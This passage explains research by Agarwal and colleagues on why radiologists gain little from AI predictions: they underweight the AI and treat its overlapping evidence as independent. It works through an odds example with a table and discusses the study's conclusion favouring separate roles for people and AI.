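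Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two mistakes in how radiologists update their beliefs. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own information. If the radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would each multiply those odds by 4 on their own, but together they multiply them by only 5 because their information overlaps.

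| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 5 | 36% |
| As if the two were independent | 16 | 64% |
| As if independent, giving the AI half its weight | 8 | 47% |

Here the two mistakes partly cancel out. If the AI saw something that the radiologist had missed, underweighting its prediction would simply waste information.

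An experiment like this has advantages over court records, because the researchers decide who receives which signal and can compare the same kind of case with and without it. Radiologists' decisions could still reflect different values, since one who especially fears missing a disease would order more follow-up tests than a colleague with the same beliefs. Researchers can separate values from beliefs by asking for the probability of disease as well as the decision, provided that the radiologists report it honestly.

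Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists cannot learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This resembles Xu's choice between an office and a social worker, except that the problem here is beliefs rather than preferences. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argued for clearly separate roles in an editorial in the Radiological Society of North America's journal (RSNA, 2025). How much a hospital would gain depends on the system it uses, and the average results may not hold for newer AI because the first version of Agarwal's study dates from 2023.
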